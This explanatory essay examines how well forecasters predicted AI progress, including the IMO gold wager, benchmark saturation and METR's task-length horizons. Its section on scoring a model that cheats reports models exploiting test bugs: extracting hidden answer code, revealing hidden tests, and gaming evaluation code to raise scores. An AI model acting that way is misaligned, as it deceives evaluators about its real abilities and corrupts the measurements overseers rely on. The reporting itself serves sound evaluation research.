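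Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so he based his 8% on past problems and medal cutoffs. He thought the hardest problems would be very difficult for machines, and gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one in any of the four contests. Gold seemed more likely to him because it can depend on luck. In some years four solved problems are enough, and a program might solve many geometry problems by mechanical calculation. One commenter, a former silver medallist who had helped choose problems for a harder contest, thought such geometry programs were already possible. Another gave gold a 30% chance, mostly because of a feeling that it would be easier than people expected.

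Manifold opened a market on the question, and in early 2022 one trader's selling lowered the price from 58% to 40%. The opening price was a better forecast than either man's, but the market was new and had few traders, so that isn't strong evidence of skill. The price rose to 69% in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal result. Its system AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language, had solved four of the six problems, so forecasters now had a recent score close to the threshold.

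In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score from an experimental language model. Willison notes that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 of 42 points. Five problems are worth exactly 35 points, the lowest score that earned gold, so each model needed full marks on all five.

The grading mattered because OpenAI would have missed gold if it had lost one more point. OpenAI had its model work in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs, which OpenAI published. Google DeepMind waited two days longer to announce its result, which Luong and Lockhart's announcement (2025) described as official. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Luong also objected that OpenAI hadn't used the competition's marking guidelines, so nobody could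 verify its claim to gold. Luong wasn't neutral, since he co-wrote Google DeepMind's announcement, but he was right that an outside grader could have taken off a point.

Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, said the organization "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much computing the companies used. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* also reports the objection that such models often write several solutions and submit the best one. Human contestants can't use copies of themselves to do the same. This is a good reason not to compare the models' scores directly with the students', but the wager was only about whether an AI could win gold within the time limits.

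The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved Yes in December 2025, after Christiano conceded. Its rules required only that he or Yudkowsky acknowledge a success, so resolving it did not require settling who had graded what. Traders had spent part of the year arguing over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that out because his criterion was an AI built before the contest in which it won gold. Some traders had pointed out that a model built later might have seen the answers.

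The wager would probably have had the opposite result under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, on which it was based. Those rules required the AI to be released as open source before the contest, and both winning models were unreleased. Yudkowsky had dropped that condition when he gave his 16%.

The outcome was weaker evidence of progress than the headlines implied. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one of the first five had been harder, both companies could have won silver instead, and Christiano could have received his fraction of a bit. Neither model solved problem 6, so the 2025 contest gave no reason to reject his separate 4% forecast about the hardest problem.

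### The forecasts for 2025

The survey organization AI Digest asked people to predict several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. It collected 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Most respondents who gave their background had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

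| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting code, and 1 means it matched a reference solution by human experts. The respondents also overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test. They predicted 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%.

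The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The combined median of 40% is close to the result partly because these errors offset each other. The starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas Epoch AI, which measured the final score, got only 18.7% for o3.

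Some respondents expected Cybench, a hacking test, to remain difficult and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it because these might alarm regulators and the public, but companies did publish them.

The respondents judged their own uncertainty better than the Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had. Their 80% intervals contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. However, fewer than half gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Some respondents also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks. They had apparently extended a trend without checking the maximum possible score.

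Specialists' forecasts have not become reliably accurate since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts predicted that in 2026 the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 33% on one of the problem sets. The problem sets differ in difficulty, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but the institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

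Other forecasts were somewhat too high, including Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 and the SWE-bench Verified forecast for 2025. The Metaculus forecast for WikiText-103, described at the start, was off by less than a point of perplexity. Perplexity on WikiText-103 was a smooth measure with a long history, which is the easiest kind to extrapolate.

### How long a benchmark lasts

All these forecasters could have checked how long similar tests took to reach *saturation*, the point where the best models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The table uses a lower threshold, the first published score above 80%, because tests differ in how close to 100% a model can get.

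| Test | Launch | First score above 80% | Months | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | January 2021 | March 2023 (86.4%) | 26 | examples in the prompt |
| MATH | March 2021 | August 2023 (84.3%) | 29 | with a tool for running code; longer without |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | November 2025 (80.9%) | 15 | developer's own scaffold |
| Cybench | August 2024 | by December 2025 (82%) | at most 16 | no hints about subtasks |
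| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 | public launch to first result above 80% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 (97.6%) | 14 | 43 corrected problems, down from 50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | not yet | more than 20 | expert questions from many fields |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | not yet (62.7%) | more than 6 | standard harness |

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them at launch. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4 set (97.6%), according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

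The fourteen months therefore run from the first version's launch to a high score on the second. A model might still answer a flawed problem correctly by guessing the intended answer. But if the reference answers to 42% of the problems had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and scores on the first version would never have passed 80%. The corrections may have affected the date as much as the new model did.

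A lower ceiling delays a milestone even if the ceiling stays above the threshold. Suppose 10% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the answer key, so the highest possible score is 90%. On the sigmoid introduced at the start, going from 50% to 80% would then take 34% longer than on a test without errors, because 80% is much closer to the maximum.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, can depend heavily on the *harness*. This is the program that presents the test to a model and passes back its actions. People can solve all of the puzzles, but the best model scored 0.50% at launch, by ARC Prize's revised figures, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for Astra on the same day in September, 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own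 features for managing what the model keeps in view. A bet that a model would reach 80% could have paid out within six months or still be open, depending on which harness its rules named.

### Whether the base rate would have done better

Dropping the two unfinished tests would make the typical lifetime look too short, because long-lasting tests are the most likely to be unfinished. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard correction, counts each unfinished test as surviving to its current age, then removes it from the calculation. The correction barely changes the median here, which is 15.5 months for the six finished tests and 16 months for all eight. With this method, the estimated chance of passing 80% is 14% within a year and 57% within a year and a half.

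The choice of tests probably matters more. These are benchmarks that people still discuss, and developers work hard on well-known benchmarks. The AI Digest survey is a partial check because its organizers chose the tests before anyone knew the results. Scores passed 80% by the end of 2025 on two of its four tests with percentage scores, counting SWE-bench Verified. That suggests a pace at least as fast as the table's, but the organizers picked tests connected with AI research, which developers also care about.

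A fair comparison can use only what forecasters knew at the time. At the end of 2024, they could have seen that scores on MMLU and MATH took 26 and 29 months to pass 80%, and assumed that newer tests would take about 27.5 months. Drawing a sigmoid curve from each surveyed test's score at the end of 2024 to 80% on its expected date then gives a forecast for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Base-rate forecast | Error of base rate (points) | Error of survey median (points) |
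|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | −5 | +7 |
| Cybench | 61% | −21 | −20 |
| OSWorld | 61% | −11 | −13 |
| FrontierMath | 50% | +10 | −1 |

The average error is 12 points for the base rate and 10 for the survey. With four tests, that is close to a tie, and the survey's small advantage comes entirely from FrontierMath. The base rate's forecast for FrontierMath is also sensitive to the starting score. It is 19% when the starting score is 2%, the level before o3.

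Knowing that test lifetimes were about to shorten wouldn't have made the estimates more accurate overall. With the later median of 16 months, the same method is almost exactly right on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, two of the tests used to calculate that median. But it overestimates OSWorld by 22 points and FrontierMath by 31, for an average error of about 14 points. Lifetimes vary too much for a single typical figure to predict scores precisely, but they are a good reason not to assume that a hard test will stay hard.

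The case for using a base rate was stronger in 2021 and 2022. Scores on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecast for MATH based on that history would have been about 49% by mid-2022. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7%, and Minerva reached 50.3%. A reader of Steinhardt's results chose LAMBADA after the fact, and a less lucky choice of test would have given a much lower forecast. Even so, forecasters should have taken the LAMBADA history into account and assigned a higher probability to a large jump in scores.

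Steinhardt's adjustment for 2023 is better evidence, because he published it beforehand. He assumed that MATH would improve at 60% of its earlier speed, which gave a forecast of 71%, within two points of the result. For MMLU he assumed 75% of the earlier speed and started from 74.2%, the score Chinchilla and Minerva could have reached together. This gave 85%, and the result was 86.4%. Both forecasts were much closer than Hypermind's. He guessed the 60% and 75% from graphs of how other benchmarks had slowed down, so their accuracy depended partly on his judgement.

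Forecasters had almost no data for estimating a base rate for the Olympiad. No system had competed for a medal before the wager, and using results from written exams would have required guessing how much harder a proof is than a short answer. The most useful information came in July 2024, when AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, with a year left for a system to solve a fifth.

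## The length of task a model can finish

Most benchmarks eventually saturate, but the testing organization METR tracks a quantity with no upper limit. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours.

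### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method using 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.
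2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a sigmoid to the results:

   chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve also gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 completes a third of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be less than four minutes.

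METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of o3, from April 2025, was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because a suite that contains easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

### The published doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested 14 models on it. This gave several new doubling times.

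| Published | Models released since | Data | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | 12 leading models, 170 tasks | 207 days | 166 to 240 |
| January 2026 | 2019 | new suite, with old values for models before 2023 | 196 days | none given |
| January 2026 | 2023 | new suite only | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| January 2026 | 2024 | new suite only | 89 days | none given |

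Growth looks faster when measured from a later date, but part of the difference comes from the change of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A later results file with 26 models, which Poleg charts, gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

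Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain task lengths, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. He could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would distort the slope.

Doubling the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes was near the start of this easy range, so some of the growth after 2023 took less improvement than the same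 proportional growth would take now.

### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The first had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for the second is

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. The forecast was less than half that and just below the interval. A forecaster working in early 2025 would have used the old suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, and would have forecast 140 minutes. The measured value on that suite was 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The forecast falls within that interval, so the old suite doesn't clearly rule out the slower trend.

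The faster rates seem to fit better, but this doesn't test them, because METR calculated them after measuring Opus 4.5, from data that included both models. A line fitted partly to a point will tend to pass near it. Starting from 60 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days gives 254 minutes and one of 89 days gives 503, both inside the interval around the measured 320 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues also report a doubling time of 143 days for models released in 2024. That rate doesn't depend on either of the two Claude models, and it gives a forecast of 225 minutes, again inside the interval. They had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on so few models. Still, a forecaster who gave it some weight would have been more accurate than one who used only the 207-day doubling time.

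### What a constant failure rate would imply

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why longer tasks fail more often. Suppose that every minute of a task, in human time, carries the same small risk of an error that ruins the result. Then

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

This is the run-length formula used for pi, with minutes in place of digits. It also relates the horizons at different success rates. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or a little over four minutes for a model whose 50% horizon is five hours.

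Opus 4.5 does not fit Ord's model, in which the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Its 50% horizon on the old suite was 289 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in October 2026 gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. Ord's model then predicts about 95 minutes at 80%, still nearly twice the measured value. Earlier models had also fallen short of the prediction, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

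Some of the gap arises because METR's curve tends to put the 80% horizon too low. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried other curves on Claude Opus 4.6 and adjusted for errors in the task lengths. This gave ratios of 0.17 to 0.20, which are closer to 0.32 but still well below it.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If half of all tasks carry ten times the error risk of the other half, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon drops to 0.24, and if they carry a hundred times the risk, it drops to 0.15. A forecaster who uses Ord's ratio to derive an 80% horizon from a 50% horizon will expect reliable performance too soon.

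Ord's model helps explain how horizons can grow so quickly. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). A forecaster who watches only short tests could conclude that progress has nearly stopped while the horizon is still doubling. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, so it explains the direction of the change better than its exact size.

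### What experts expected for the end of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast therefore implied only 18 minutes of growth in almost eight months. Even if horizons doubled only every 207 days, they would grow that much in about four weeks. Growth at that rate from 8 May would bring the horizon to about 7 hours by the end of December, and a doubling time of 131 days would bring it to about 11 hours. Kwa and colleagues had found that 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate as 50% horizons, so the experts had no obvious reason to expect much slower growth. Some of them may have answered before METR published the new figure.

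### Why recent horizons are hard to measure

By then METR was running out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert counts only five tasks of that length.

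The fitted horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve because there are so few long tasks. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep curves that had been mistakenly included in the fitting program. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The correction solved only part of the problem. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so failures on easy tasks can raise the horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

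The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. Errors in the task lengths add uncertainty. About 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are the most likely to be too high. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizon by another 25% to 40%.

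Most of these alternatives fall within METR's wide intervals, but they can change a forecast by months. The difference between 7 and 12 hours is about three quarters of a doubling, or about 97 days if task length doubles every 131 days.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported finding more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

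| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the wrong skill. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

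The gap between the first and last figures is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half at 131 days per doubling. It matters more than any plausible error in the trend over a year, so a bet on when a model will reach 100 hours has to specify how to count cheating. The wording of the prompt can also affect how often a model cheats, so a fixed scoring rule alone doesn't make tests with different instructions comparable.

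GPT-5.6 Sol may not have been the first model whose score depended on whether cheating counted as success. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news article, reports that the earlier OpenAI model scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counted.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

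This allows a fairer test of the rates from January. Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days give horizons of about 14, 24 and 48 hours. If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the fastest rate came closest. The comparison is rough because the suite changed and Opus 4.5 might have a different horizon on the new tasks, but the slowest rate's estimate is too low by nearly a factor of three.

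The result is also evidence against the sigmoid that Ge, Bastani and Bastani had fitted, which is steepest in June 2025. METR had objected to such curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029. That horizon is just over two doublings from 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model would reach it around April 2027, and even if each takes 207 days, around November 2027. They also said 2027 was possible if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

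Models did poorly on two new tests of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast for work that a program can check may therefore be far too optimistic for work that an expert must judge.

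### Objections to the tasks and the 50% threshold

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR uses contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of people to time them. METR admits that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which rarely comes with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. That supports relying on the rate of improvement more than on the task lengths measured in hours.

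The sample of people mostly affects the hours too. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would shift a forecast date by about five months.

*How to game the METR plot* raises another problem with task selection. The original suite had only 14 samples between one and four hours long, so a developer could raise its model's horizon considerably by training on a few relevant topics. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) concedes that having so few tasks longer than two hours had become a problem. The note's author, who helped develop the method, also mentions a set of freelance programming jobs where price did not predict whether models succeeded, even though it should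 roughly track an engineer's hours. He does not know why.

METR has partly answered the criticism that its choice of tasks produced the trend. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and other programming tests, with doubling times of two to six months. But the answers to those tests are also easy to check. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

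One objection to the 50% threshold is that nobody would hand over work to a program that fails half the time. METR agrees that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more, but says it can't measure such rates with its current task suite. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon is a partial substitute, but it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If a model improves only on hard tasks, the curve can become shallower, which lowers the model's 80% horizon.

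Horizons appear much shorter in data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

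Naam is right about the level. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with Astra's work week. The March figures give about 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of five months. That is longer than 3.6 months but shorter than the 207 days (about seven months) in the original paper, though the estimate is very rough because it uses only two points per month. Naam himself looks at the 80% horizon from June to October and finds that it grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

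Familiarity with the work may explain much of the difference in level. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software, and that models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If OpenAI's hours are for researchers who already know the code, a two-hour task there could take a newcomer a day or more.
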